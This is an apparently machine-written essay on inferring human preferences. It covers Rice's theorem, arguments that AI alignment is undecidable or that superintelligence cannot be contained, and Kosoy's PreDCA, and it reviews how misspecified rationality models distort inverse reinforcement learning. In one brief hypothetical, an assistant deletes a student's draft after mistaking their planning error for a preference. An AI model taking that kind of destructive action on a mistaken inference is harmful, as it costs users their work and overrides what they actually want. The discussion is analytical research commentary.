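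In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, David Lewis (1983) concedes that he had stated the problem "in an unduly individualistic way". Karl belongs to a kind of creature, so facts about other people can help us interpret him. If most of Nadia's colleagues also take cake they say they don't want, and take less of it when it is out of sight, it becomes more plausible that the sight of food tempts people. But this inference assumes that Nadia's mind works like theirs and that what they say about cake is mostly sincere.

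Philosophers also disagree about what it means if two interpretations satisfy every principle equally well. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* traces this debate from W. V. Quine through Davidson and Lewis to Daniel Dennett. Quine held that several incompatible translations of a language can fit all the facts about its speakers. If there is no further fact about which interpretation is right, the canteen's program isn't missing any information about Nadia's attitude to cake, though its designers would still have to decide where to put the cake.

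## Reading preferences from a program instead of from behaviour

The designers might hope to settle the question about the cake by examining Nadia's brain. Suppose they had a complete model of it that runs on a computer, or the customer were a program and they had its source code. The learner could then run the customer in any situation and inspect the mechanism that produces the orders. This helps only if the learner can answer questions about code and the code shows which part of the mechanism is the goal.

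### What Rice's theorem rules out

No program can correctly answer, for every customer program, even a simple question about preferences, such as whether the customer ever orders liver when curry is available.

Suppose a program T could read any customer's program and decide whether that customer ever orders liver when curry is available. Given any program p, we could write a customer that first runs p and then, if p halts, orders liver whenever it is on the menu. If p never halts, the customer never orders anything. T's answer about this customer would therefore reveal whether p halts. No program can solve the halting problem, so T cannot exist.

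*Rice's theorem*, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends this to every non-trivial property of what a program computes, meaning any property that some programs have and others lack. The proof uses a program that never outputs anything and a program q, chosen so that exactly one of the two has the property. For any program p, we can write a program that runs p first and then behaves like q. This combined program behaves like q if p halts and like the silent program otherwise, so a test for the property would solve the halting problem.

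The problem arises with customers who fail to order, but also with the customer described earlier, who orders soup until p halts and fish after that, even though this customer orders promptly every day.

The theorem rules out a single procedure that is right about all programs, but it allows proofs about particular ones. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement but we can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. For a customer program that stores a number for each dish and always picks the dish with the highest number on the menu, if curry's number is higher than liver's, we can easily prove that it never orders liver when curry is available, however long the menu is.

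The theorem also allows answers to bounded questions. If a customer without memory faces only the canteen's 4,095 menus and takes at most a thousand steps to choose, a program can check every menu in about four million steps. A canteen could also admit only customers whose programmers supply a proof of good behaviour, which can be checked mechanically even though it may be very hard to find. The canteen would then never admit a harmful customer, but it would turn away some harmless ones.

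### Claims that alignment is undecidable

Several papers use these theorems to argue that nobody can guarantee the safety of advanced AI. For example, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) argues from the theorems of Gödel and Turing that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable ways.

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) presents a widely reported version of the argument. It defines the "harming problem" as deciding whether running a given program on a given input will harm people. It then describes a program that takes a Turing machine and its input, runs the machine, and then executes a routine that harms humans. This program does harm exactly when the machine halts, so an algorithm that solved the harming problem would also solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

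This proof keeps R fixed and varies only its input, so replying that engineers study particular programs doesn't fully answer it. If a single program will run whatever it is given, no algorithm can tell in general which inputs will lead to harm. The conclusion about superintelligence therefore explicitly assumes that such a machine must be able to simulate any Turing machine on any input. CSER objects that engineers could build a machine that doesn't execute arbitrary subroutines. A person with pencil and paper could also carry out any algorithm, but people have reasons for the ones they choose. Alfonseca and colleagues had argued that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, which couldn't handle problems like epidemics and poverty, but this is an engineering claim that computability theory can't settle.

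In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned. They propose building systems only from components that provably have the desired property, combined by operations that preserve it. This produces an infinite family of systems that need no further test. They define the property through a *judge function*, which takes a system's input and output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. For any system that always halts, they also describe a filter that runs the judge on each output and replaces rejected outputs with harmless ones.

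Halting is not enough to make alignment decidable, despite the paper's title. The customer who switches from soup to fish reaches a decision every day, but whether the switch will ever happen is still undecidable in general, because there are infinitely many days to check. Besides halting, exhaustive checking requires either a finite set of inputs, such as the 2ᴸ possible inputs to a neural network that reads L bits, or a final state that the system must reach by a known time. The filter avoids this difficulty because it checks only the outputs that the system produces.

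Melo and colleagues point out that a decidable system may still be misaligned, and that checking it may take impractically long. They also suggest making a system stop by subtracting a penalty that grows until it exceeds any possible reward. But this works only if the system maximises the objective its designers specified, which is what they wanted to verify.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) makes the most direct criticism in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. An algorithm can decide whether one fixed finite system has a given property, though in the worst case the problem is PSPACE-hard, or at least as hard as any problem solvable with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. But a general system needs a guarantee for every finite configuration it might turn into, and Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no program can list all the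 statements of first-order logic that hold in every finite structure. Gumbau Mezquita then applies Rice's theorem to systems that rewrite their own code, and shows that for some rewriting rules, no algorithm can always tell whether the next version will still be safe.

These results again rule out only a universal test. The proof about the customer who picks the highest number covers every finite menu, even though no algorithm can decide all statements of that form. A system could likewise adopt only changes to itself that come with a proof, though it would then reject some good ones.

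A bigger gap for value learning is that these papers take the judge function or the definition of harm as given, while the canteen's designers are still trying to write theirs.

### Two programs with the same orders

Rice's theorem is about what a program computes, but a goal may depend on how the program computes it. Questions about a program's text can be easy to answer. Gumbau Mezquita gives the example of checking whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, which we can do by counting them.

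Two programs order from a canteen whose menu can be any selection of curry, soup and salad. The first stores the numbers 3, 2 and 1 for these dishes and searches the menu for the dish with the highest number. The second is a table with seven rows, one for each possible menu, that lists the dish to order. Given the same menu, both programs always order the same dish.

We can tell the two programs apart by editing them. If we change the first customer's number for salad to 4, it chooses salad on all three menus where it used to choose something else. The same change in the table requires editing three rows. With 12 dishes, moving the least preferred dish to the top requires changing one number in the first program and 2,047 rows in the second.

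The first customer seems to have a goal, and the second only habits. If so, we can learn from the code whether a customer has a goal or only habits, which we could not learn from any amount of behaviour. The code is also evidence against the indifferent explanation of the first customer, in which the planner ignores the reward function, because changing the stored numbers changes the orders.

A third customer stores −3, −2 and −1 and returns the dish with the lowest number. It too orders curry first, then soup, then salad. Its numbers could be penalties that it avoids or, as in the negated pair, rewards that it minimises. Even after reading every line of the program, the learner needs a convention to choose between these readings, such as "a program prefers what its search routine brings about". That convention is easy to accept here but harder to apply to a brain, where nobody has marked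 which cells store the numbers and which do the searching.

Rice's theorem also applies here. Whether a subroutine finds the highest number depends on what it computes, so no general method can recognise every search routine. A learner could look only for particular ways of writing one.

### Labels for the parts

Armstrong distinguishes three levels of knowledge about an agent. *Black-box* knowledge covers what the agent would do in every situation. *White-box* knowledge adds the algorithm, including its modules and connections but without meaningful names for them. *Structured white-box* knowledge adds labels such as "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selector". Many algorithms can produce the same behaviour, and many labellings can fit the same algorithm.

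If we require only that the labels form a sensible diagram, in which beliefs and preferences feed into an action selector, we could draw the action selector around nearly the whole brain and label two of the wires leading into it "beliefs" and "preferences". This is the indifferent explanation again. Expanding the "preferences" box until it contains almost everything gives the greedy one. Armstrong thinks that favouring simplicity works well for inferring an algorithm from behaviour, but not for labelling the algorithm's parts. The degenerate labellings are simple because they don't have to specify where the real boundaries lie.

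Armstrong proposes adding assumptions about what the labels mean. Preferences should change more slowly than beliefs, for example, so a module that changes with every observation probably doesn't hold preferences. Other assumptions could connect the mechanism to ordinary judgements about people, such as that a red face and shouting indicate anger. Designers have to supply these assumptions, because a brain scan doesn't come with labels. He hopes that a few of them will be enough for an algorithm to find the right modules, but he thinks beliefs, preferences and biases may be too entangled to separate even with a large set of examples.

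One commenter is more optimistic, arguing that preferences make behaviour easier to predict. If we know which goal each hockey team wants to score in, we can easily describe what changes when the teams switch ends. A learner that looks for short descriptions might therefore discover preferences unaided. Another commenter suggests that preferences could be a function of many parts of the brain that only onlookers compute. In that case, even a perfect search of the code would find no module to label.

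### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, ask whether we should attribute a goal to a system in the first place. They formalise Dennett's distinction between explaining a thing mechanically and explaining it by its beliefs and desires. A *device* is a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an *agent* is a system described by the utility function it pursues. The observer begins with equal probabilities for the two and applies Bayes' rule:

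P(agent | behaviour) = M(agent) / (M(agent) + M(device)).

Here M(agent) is the probability of the behaviour averaged over all the candidate agents, and M(device) is its average over all the candidate devices.

In the three-dish canteen, there are 6 strict rankings of the dishes and 24 possible tables. Suppose the observer considers all rankings equally likely for an agent, which always picks its favourite, and all tables equally likely for a device. If a customer's seven choices fit a ranking, an agent would make those choices with probability 1/6 and a device with probability 1/24. If agents and devices were equally likely beforehand, the customer is an agent with probability 80%. With 12 dishes, there are about 2^29 rankings and 2^10,300 tables, so the observer would be practically certain that such a customer was an agent.

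The search program and the lookup table get the same verdict, because only their orders count. Orseau and colleagues accept this consequence. One network in the go-playing program AlphaGo plays well without searching ahead. Describing it mechanically takes a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win" is a short description. For them, whether something is an agent depends on which description works better for a given observer.

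They tested the idea on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The candidate devices reacted only to the square ahead and the last move, and the candidate agents headed for one of the balloons with some rate of error. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the odds were about 900 to 1 that it was an agent. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were hundreds of millions to one that it was a device. In another trial it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, and still counted as an agent by a wide margin. But a triangle that headed for one balloon and then turned towards another counted as an agent only if the observer allowed for changes of goal.

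This version is easy to compute because it has so few candidates, and the choice of candidates also deals with most of the degenerate explanations. The greedy reward function isn't among the four goals. The indifferent explanation becomes the rival hypothesis that the triangle is a device. The negated pair mostly disappears because agents head towards their goals. However, the permitted error rate goes up to 100%, so if a triangle always moved the wrong way, the hypothesis that it was trying to reach a balloon and always erring could still gain some support.

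If the devices include every program, weighted as in Solomonoff induction, one of them is an interpreter that reads a utility function and acts as an agent with that function would. Any agent is then also a device with a slightly longer program, so no evidence can favour "agent" by more than a fixed factor. Orseau and colleagues suggest a computable prior that also penalises running time. But if the prior penalises devices for their computation and doesn't penalise agents for their planning, everything may look like an agent, including a customer whose only goal is to do whatever they do. To compensate, Orseau and colleagues suggest doubling the penalty for the length of a utility function.

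### Scoring a goal by skill and simplicity

The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy has proposed attributing a utility function to a program if the program is good at achieving it and the function is simple. Let π* be the program's policy and U a candidate utility function. Draw a random policy π from some fixed distribution, and define

g(U) = −log₂ Pr[U(π) ≥ U(π*)].

Each extra bit of g(U) halves the share of random policies that do at least as well as the program under U. The probability that U is the program's utility function is then proportional to 2^(g(U) − K(U)), where K(U) is the Kolmogorov complexity of U.

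Suppose Nadia chooses between a healthier and a less healthy dessert 1,000 times. She picks the healthier one 900 times, and takes cake the 100 times she can see it. A random policy makes each choice with a fair coin toss.

| Candidate utility function | Random policies that do at least as well | g in bits |
|---|---|---|
| One point for each healthier dessert | 1 in 2⁵³⁵ | 535 |
| One point for each less healthy dessert | Almost all | About 0 |
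| The same utility for every outcome | All | 0 |
| One point for each choice that matches Nadia's | 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 1,000 |
| Minus one point for each choice that matches Nadia's | All | 0 |

The definition assumes that people are better than chance at getting what they want. That rules out indifference, the anti-greedy explanation and the wish for unhealthy food. But the greedy explanation has the highest g, so only its complexity can count against it.

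If Nadia's lapses followed no pattern, listing which of the 1,000 choices they were would take about 464 bits, almost cancelling the greedy explanation's lead of 465 bits. But her lapses do follow a pattern, and a rule like "unless cake is in sight" might take only 50 bits to write. The greedy explanation then wins by more than 400 bits, and the learner concludes that Nadia wants to eat healthily except when she can see cake. The more predictable a weakness is, the more this score favours counting it as a want. More generally, one commenter on the proposal pointed out that when a person's choices outnumber the bits needed to describe the person's brain, the winning utility function may be "act exactly as this brain would".

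We could instead draw the random policies from a distribution that favours short programs. A random policy would then be more likely to match Nadia exactly, because a program of moderate length does so. But it would also be more likely to pursue a real goal. A program that always picks the healthier dessert is hardly longer than a definition of "healthier", so g(U) can't exceed K(U) by more than a small constant, which is another form of the interpreter problem.

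A reader made much the same objection to the version in Kosoy (2023), *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, arguing that explicit optimisers can have short programs and so may get low scores. Kosoy replied that she expects this version to be only a toy model, and that a more realistic one would take running time into account.

The score is also hard to compute. In the dessert example, a program can calculate g exactly, but it can approximate K(U) only from above. Each shorter description it finds raises a candidate's score, so the leading candidate could change at any point. When performance depends on a Solomonoff prior over environments, as in Kosoy's theory, even a policy's performance is uncomputable.

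Another reader challenged Kosoy's conjecture that a sufficiently goal-directed policy has an essentially unique utility function. If we change the utilities only in situations that the policy never reaches, the policy remains optimal. For example, whether a bizarre go position is worth −1 or −1.01 should make no difference to a winning strategy. Kosoy agreed that the conjecture was false as stated. A program that stores a number for each position would contain the value in its code, but the definition can't use it because it depends on the program only through its policy.

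Kosoy's proposal for an AI that helps its user applies this definition. She first called the proposal PreDCA, for "Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance", and later renamed it Physicalist Superimitation. The AI looks for its *precursors*, the agents that could have prevented it from existing by acting differently. For the canteen's program, these might include the engineer who wrote it and the manager who bought it, but not necessarily Nadia. To find them, the AI has to work out which programs are running in the world, which it does by checking, for each program, whether the world would look different if its output were different. It then picks the highest-scoring program and utility function for each candidate user, and uses further criteria to discard implausible users such as distant aliens. Finally, it maximises the utility function that remains, or a combination if there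 are several.

The proposal relies on Kosoy's theory of infra-Bayesian physicalism, which lets the AI be uncertain about the results of computations as well as about the physical world. She explains the underlying idea in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). The agent has a convex set of probability distributions rather than a single one, and it chooses the plan whose worst expected value across the set is highest. PreDCA defines mathematically what the AI should do, but leaves open what algorithm could do it.

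The AI serves the utility function its user had before the AI existed. If the user is Nadia, the AI gains nothing by hypnotising her into craving plain rice, because it can't change what she wanted in the past. But Nadia also took cake whenever she saw it back then, so the AI still needs a score that distinguishes a want from a predictable weakness.

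## Models of bounded rationality and the cost of getting them wrong

Nadia's behaviour alone can't show which of her choices are mistakes, so someone has to give the canteen's program a model of human error before it can infer her preferences. Researchers have proposed many such models, including ones based on random noise, temptation, false beliefs and unfinished planning. All of them are simplifications, so we also need to know how much a small error in the model matters.

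### Turning noise into numbers

The most common model is Boltzmann-rationality, which goes back to work by the psychologist R. Duncan Luce in 1959. For two dishes, its formula rearranges to

β · (u(curry) − u(soup)) = ln(P(curry) / P(soup)).

Suppose Nadia picks curry on 70% of the days when she can have either curry or soup. The right-hand side is then ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. If her consistency β is 1, curry is worth 0.85 more to her than soup. If β is 2, the gap is 0.42. Recording another year of her lunches would make the 70% estimate more precise, but one choice rate can't determine both the gap and β.

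This ambiguity is harmless as long as a single β applies to all her choices, because doubling β and halving every utility changes only the unit of utility. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proves that a learner whose only error is a wrong β still ranks every policy correctly.

Assuming a constant β leads to errors when β varies. Suppose Nadia picks curry over soup on 70% of quiet days, when her β is 2, and soup over salad on 70% of hectic days, when her β is 1. Her utility for curry is then 0.42 higher than for soup, and her utility for soup is 0.85 higher than for salad. A program that assumes a constant β would infer that the two gaps are equal, and so rate a certain soup as exactly as good as an even chance of curry or salad, when the gamble is actually worse by 0.21.

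The model also assumes that errors are random. If Nadia takes cake every time she sees it, the only conclusion the formula allows is that she values cake more than apples. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model can predict this person's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what they value.

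### Temptation and false beliefs

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman built two weaknesses into their model of the chooser. The first is *hyperbolic discounting*, which multiplies the value of an outcome d steps away by 1/(1 + kd), where k sets how impatient the chooser is. Unlike the constant discount factor used so far, hyperbolic discounting can change the chooser's ranking of outcomes as they get closer.

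Suppose k is 1, cake gives Nadia 5 units of pleasure at once, and an apple gives her 8 units of well-being the next day. At the counter, cake is worth 5 and the apple 8/2 = 4, so she takes the cake. The day before, cake is worth 5/2 = 2.5 and the apple 8/3 = 2.67, so she sincerely plans to have the apple. With a constant discount factor, the passing of a day would change both values in the same proportion, so she would never switch.

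A *naive* chooser doesn't foresee the switch. A *sophisticated* one does, and might order in advance or avoid the dessert counter.

The second weakness is false belief. The chooser maximises expected utility according to its own beliefs, which may be wrong. Nadia, for example, might take the cake because she thinks it is sugar-free. The learner begins with a range of possible utilities, beliefs, values of k, noise levels and types of chooser, and uses Bayes' rule to update their probabilities together.

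In one test, a simulated agent walked through a small town three times. It ended up at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once, having taken a longer route to the café that kept it away from the doughnuts. A learner without hyperbolic discounting concluded that the agent preferred doughnuts and treated the trip to the café as noise. The full model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, and 54% of 50 human judges agreed. (The paper reports a margin of error of 7 percentage points, but for 50 people this is one standard error. The 95% margin is about 14 points, so the result is compatible with an even split.)

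In a second test, 120 people who had seen the agent visit the café twice rated ready-made explanations of its route. They gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the agent gave in to temptation or avoided it. Another 71 people, who had not seen those visits, wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation, and the model also gave those explanations more weight.

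These tests show that the model's interpretations of behaviour roughly match those of onlookers. They do not show whether the onlookers are right, and Evans and colleagues listed finding a better standard as a priority.

### Plans that stop short

People also make mistakes because they can't think everything through. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, model a planner that searches through a limited, random number of possible situations, carries out the most promising partial plan, and then searches again. In one of their mazes, an agent that wants a blue gem uses its first key on a nearby door and can then never reach the gem. The learner still infers that the agent wanted the blue gem, because an agent with that goal could have chosen this plan after a short search.

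Eight people watched ten routes of this kind and guessed the goal as each one unfolded. The learner's guesses correlated with theirs at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for a baseline that assumed perfect planning with Boltzmann noise in the actions.

In simulated trials in this type of maze, the new method identified the right gem 74% of the time by three-quarters of the way through a route. The baseline managed 33%, no better than guessing among three gems. Much of this difference arose because the baseline plans for the whole maze in advance and couldn't finish the computation. When the researchers specified beforehand which situations would come up, its accuracy rose to 80%. In a much smaller taxi problem, where the baseline could finish, it outperformed the new method by 92% to 67%.

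The method also identified the goals of five human volunteers 79% of the time in the maze and 73% in a word-building puzzle. But it only had to choose from short lists of possible goals, and nobody has such a list for Nadia's life.

*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) treats the amount of thinking an agent does as a hidden quantity to infer along with its goal. The paper points out that the Boltzmann model can't represent the difficulty of a decision. Suppose two menus offer the same dishes, but one lists Nadia's favourite on the front and the other lists it on page six. The Boltzmann model gives her the same chance of ordering it from either menu, because the probability depends only on how much she values the dish, not on the effort of finding it.

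Their method works for any procedure that improves its answer step by step. A calculation with a budget of 20 steps also produces the answers for all the smaller budgets, so trying every budget takes no longer than trying the largest. They tested the method on three tasks.

| Task | Data | Accuracy with hidden budget | Accuracy of the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the next move in a maze | Simulated agents that look 1 to 20 steps ahead | 44% | 20% (Boltzmann noise) |
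| Guess which of three colours a speaker means | 46,994 rounds between people, grouped by skill | 84.0% | 83.9% (Boltzmann noise) |
| The same | The same rounds, grouped by difficulty | 82.7% | 83.5% (Boltzmann noise) |
| Predict the next move in chess | Human games, grouped by the player's rating | 44.2% | 43.8% (a different search setting) |

The only large improvement is in the maze, where the simulated agents behaved exactly as the method assumes. With people, the methods are nearly tied. The inferred budgets do make sense, since they rise with a chess player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed per move.

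The two human tasks are limited as tests of value learning because the learner knew the goal from the start. Chess players want to win and the speakers want their partners to understand them, so the learner had to infer only their budgets. In the maze, it had to infer both the goal and the budgets. It recovered the budgets almost perfectly but still mispredicted more than half of the moves, which Jacob and colleagues attribute to errors in the inferred rewards.

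### The price of thinking

According to the theory of *resource rationality*, people think about a decision only as long as further thought is worth the effort, which would explain why Nadia stops reading at page two. The best amount of thinking maximises the expected utility of the resulting choice minus the disutility of the effort needed to reach it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use this principle to justify their planner, which seldom makes very long plans because they take a lot of effort.

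To use the theory, a learner needs to know what thinking costs, and choices may not reveal this. Suppose Nadia reads the menu one dish at a time, and each new dish is equally likely to be worth anything between 0 and s. If the best dish so far is worth x, reading about one more improves on it by

(s − x)² / 2s

on average. She should stop when this amount falls to the cost c of reading about another dish. If s is 8 and c is 1, she stops as soon as she finds a dish worth at least 4. If s is 2 and c is 1/4, she stops at 1. In both cases she takes the first dish in the upper half of the range, so her orders are the same.

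Her orders reveal only the ratio of c to s, but their actual sizes matter when the program compares lunch with other things. If s is 8, Nadia would pay four times as much for a better lunch or to avoid reading the menu. The program could learn which values are right by offering her a shortlist for £1. Timing her would help less, because it wouldn't show how much she minds each minute.

The theory also needs limits on the resources that thinking can require. If we can set the amount separately for each train of thought, then any behaviour is resource-rational, because we can say that whatever thought would have led Nadia to choose differently required too much. Choosing the cake could then be rational for someone who finds it very tiring to think about next year's health while standing at the counter.

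### Learning the errors from data

Assuming that people have one specific bias is risky. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated how long the paper would take. But a learner that assumes hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and an assistant acting on this inference might delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

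This is why they tried to learn the planner with a neural network in the grid experiments described earlier. One version of their method assumed that people are nearly optimal, and the other assumed that the true rewards are known for some tasks.

Learning the planner worked better on average than assuming one, in tests on twelve types of simulated agent. Rewards inferred by the two versions that learned the planner achieved an average of 86% and 90% of the maximum, compared with 67% for a network that assumed perfect rationality and 80% for one that assumed Boltzmann noise.

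The network was a weak point because it can only approximate planning. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact calculation, the inferred rewards earned 98% for a perfectly rational agent, while those from either learning version earned less than 90%. Although the exact calculation made no allowance for bias, it earned at least 96% for agents that were overconfident, overcautious or prone to temptation. For agents that chose with Boltzmann noise, it earned 92% if the agent was also overcautious, about 48% if it was also prone to temptation, and only 9% if it was otherwise rational.

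In these grids, ignoring a systematic bias lowered the learner's performance fairly little, while ignoring noise could lower it anywhere from a few points to almost completely, depending on the agent. Shah and colleagues suggest that assuming optimality can work so well for agents without noise because even a biased agent usually ends up at the best square, so its destination reveals the reward. This would not hold at the dessert counter, where Nadia's weakness determines where she ends up. Shah and colleagues conclude that for the foreseeable future, learners will need both data and built-in knowledge about known human biases.

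### Which errors the standard models tolerate

A good fit to a person's choices doesn't show that a model of how they choose is right. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* notes that the maximum-entropy model can explain any policy that gives every action some probability. If the model is wrong, the method still returns a well-defined reward function, but it may not be the person's.

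In their 2022 paper, Skalse and Abate work out which errors are harmless. They cover the three most common models. The first is perfect rationality. The second is Boltzmann-rationality, in which the chooser picks actions noisily but values each one as if all later choices would be perfect. The third is *maximum causal entropy*, the model from the two-canteen example, in which the chooser gets a bonus for spreading its choices. They assume the learner has unlimited data and knows how the environment works.

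| Assumed model | Learner still finds the best policy if | Learner still ranks all policies correctly if |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | The model is exactly right | Never guaranteed, even if the model is right |
| Boltzmann-rationality | The person takes every action sometimes and the best action most often | Only β is wrong |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple condition | Only the weight on the bonus is wrong |

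The condition for Boltzmann-rationality allows Nadia's errors to follow any pattern, provided that her most frequent choice in each situation is the best one. If she takes the apple, the better choice, nine times out of ten overall but always takes cake when she can see it, the condition fails for that situation, and the program will serve her cake whenever she can see it.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. If Nadia has false beliefs, the learner makes the second error, because she plans with different probabilities from the ones it assumes. Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan found in 2020 that a learner can also go catastrophically wrong if it is mistaken about which options a person had.

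A small error in the assumed discount factor can lead to a large error in the learned reward. Skalse and Abate presumed otherwise in 2022, but proved this in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). They measure the distance between two reward functions after removing differences that don't affect the ranking of policies, such as potential shaping and the choice of unit. The distance is 0 if the two rank all policies in the same order and 1 if the orders are opposite. If the assumed discount factor is wrong at all, the distance between the learned and true rewards cannot be guaranteed to stay below any bound smaller than 0.5. The same is true if the assumed transition probabilities are wrong.

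The example of the two canteens on the river shows why. Suppose Nadia's discount factor is 0.9 and the program assumes 0.91. Her behaviour doesn't determine the potential of canteen B, so the program might return a reward function in which that potential is 1,000. This addition would cancel out if her discount factor were 0.91, but at 0.9 it leaves a remainder of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 for every day that ends at B. Anyone who plans for Nadia with this reward function and the correct discount factor will send her across the bridge, although crossing lowers her true reward by 1 and gains her nothing. A smaller error in the discount factor would need a larger potential to have the same effect, but nothing in her behaviour limits the potential.

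This matters because nobody knows people's discount factors precisely, and published estimates vary a good deal. One remedy is to exclude reward functions with such large potentials, but Skalse and Abate point out that designers would have to be sure this didn't exclude the true one.

A second theorem concerns small errors in predicted behaviour. Suppose Nadia values curry 0.01 more than soup and β is 1. She then chooses curry 50.25% of the time. If she valued soup 0.01 more, she would choose curry 49.75% of the time. A model that is off by half a percentage point can therefore lead to the opposite conclusion about which dish she prefers. Skalse and Abate prove that every model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward has this problem, including the Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models.

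Their measure counts this as the largest possible error because it doesn't depend on how much is at stake. If β is 1, mixing up two dishes that are 0.01 apart hardly matters. But the same 50.25% could come from a very erratic chooser with a β of 0.01, and the gap would then be 1. Getting β wrong was harmless when the model was otherwise perfect, but here β determines how much harm a small flaw in the model can do.

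### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They do prove that when actions are continuous, for any data and any assumed model, there is a possible chooser who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose reward function is far from the inferred one. But they construct this chooser by changing the probabilities of precisely the actions that appear in the data, and they consider it unlikely that a model would be wrong about just those actions in practice.

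Their positive result is a bound. If θ stands for the numbers that define the reward function, then on average

(inferred θ − true θ)² ≤ (2/c) × (model error).

The model error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The constant c comes from assuming *strong log-concavity*, which means that the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against θ, bends downwards everywhere by at least a certain amount. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes them switch to vanilla.

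Suppose Nadia chooses curry over soup 70% of the time, but the program's model, given her true utilities, predicts 72%. The model error is about 0.001. With β = 1 and choice rates between 10% and 90%, c is at least 0.09, so the error in the inferred utility gap is at most about 0.15. The program infers a gap of 0.75 when the true gap is 0.85, so the actual error is 0.10. A more accurate model would give a smaller bound.

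This is consistent with Skalse and Abate. If potential shaping leaves behaviour unchanged, the curve is flat in that direction, so the assumption can hold only if the candidate rewards exclude shaping. Hong and colleagues assume that the data determine a unique reward, because they regard ambiguity as a separate question. The discount-factor example shows that the two questions interact, since the error caused harm through a potential that behaviour didn't determine.

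It is also unclear how often people satisfy the assumption. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates it, but report that many natural biases satisfy it. In grid worlds and a spacecraft-landing game, with both simulated and human players, they found that small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the reward. Skalse and Abate object that the assumption is hard to interpret, and that two reward functions can assign similar values but rank policies in opposite orders.

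### What mistakes can reveal

With the right model, a person's mistakes can even help an observer infer their preferences. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, describe a driver merging onto a road. A rational driver merges and stays in lane whether or not they like to go fast, so an observer can't infer this preference from the manoeuvre. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake if they like speed and stays in lane if they don't.

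They tested this by changing one part of the rational planning calculation at a time. Some simulated people were too optimistic, for example, while others overestimated their control over chance, remembered only the best moment of an experience, or felt losses more strongly than gains. Each acted in 20 small random environments, and a learner that knew the person's exact bias had to work out which of 64 reward functions the person had. For every bias except the uneven weighting of gains and losses, at least one strength of the bias made the person's reward function easier to infer than a perfectly rational person's.

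The comparison somewhat favours the biases, because it uses the most informative strength of each, and many other strengths made inference harder. The result also depends on the learner knowing the bias. When the learner wrongly assumed that a biased person was rational apart from random noise, it could do worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. A learner that knew the type of bias but not its exact strength still did better than one that assumed noisy rationality.

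Chan and colleagues used simulated people because no one can check an inference about a real person's reward function. An experimenter could ask volunteers what they want, but would then need a model of how their answers relate to what they actually want, and would not notice an error in that model.

A more cautious learner could assume only that people don't do too badly, without specifying which bias causes their mistakes. Lazzati and Metelli's 2025 framework allows this assumption in the form of a limit t on how far a person's total reward falls below the best possible. Suppose each dessert is worth between 0 and 1, and Nadia takes 18 apples and 2 slices of cake. If t is 0, she must like them equally. If t is 1, an apple could be worth up to 0.5 more than a slice of cake, or a slice of cake up to about 0.06 more than an apple.

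This assumption can still be false. If an apple is worth 0.8 more to her than cake, she loses 1.6 in total by choosing cake twice. That is more than t allows, so the program's range excludes the true value. Raising t to 2 would include it, but the range would then extend from cake being 0.11 better to the apple being 1 point better. The designers have to choose between a wider range and a greater risk of being wrong, and they can't determine the right t from her dessert choices.

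### Preferences pooled from many people

So far the program has studied one customer at a time, but developers of language models often pool many people's judgements. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of answers, and the developers fit a single utility function to all the comparisons, usually with the Boltzmann formula. This treats disagreement between people as noise in one person's choices.

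Suppose 80% of the canteen's customers like peanut curry one point more than soup, and the other 20% are allergic to peanuts, so the curry is 50 points worse for them. Every customer always chooses the dish that is better for them. In the pooled data, customers choose curry over soup 80% of the time, so with β = 1 the program infers that curry is better by ln 4, or about 1.39 points, and would serve it to everyone. But if we can compare the customers' utilities at all, the average difference between curry and soup is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 50 = −9.2 points.

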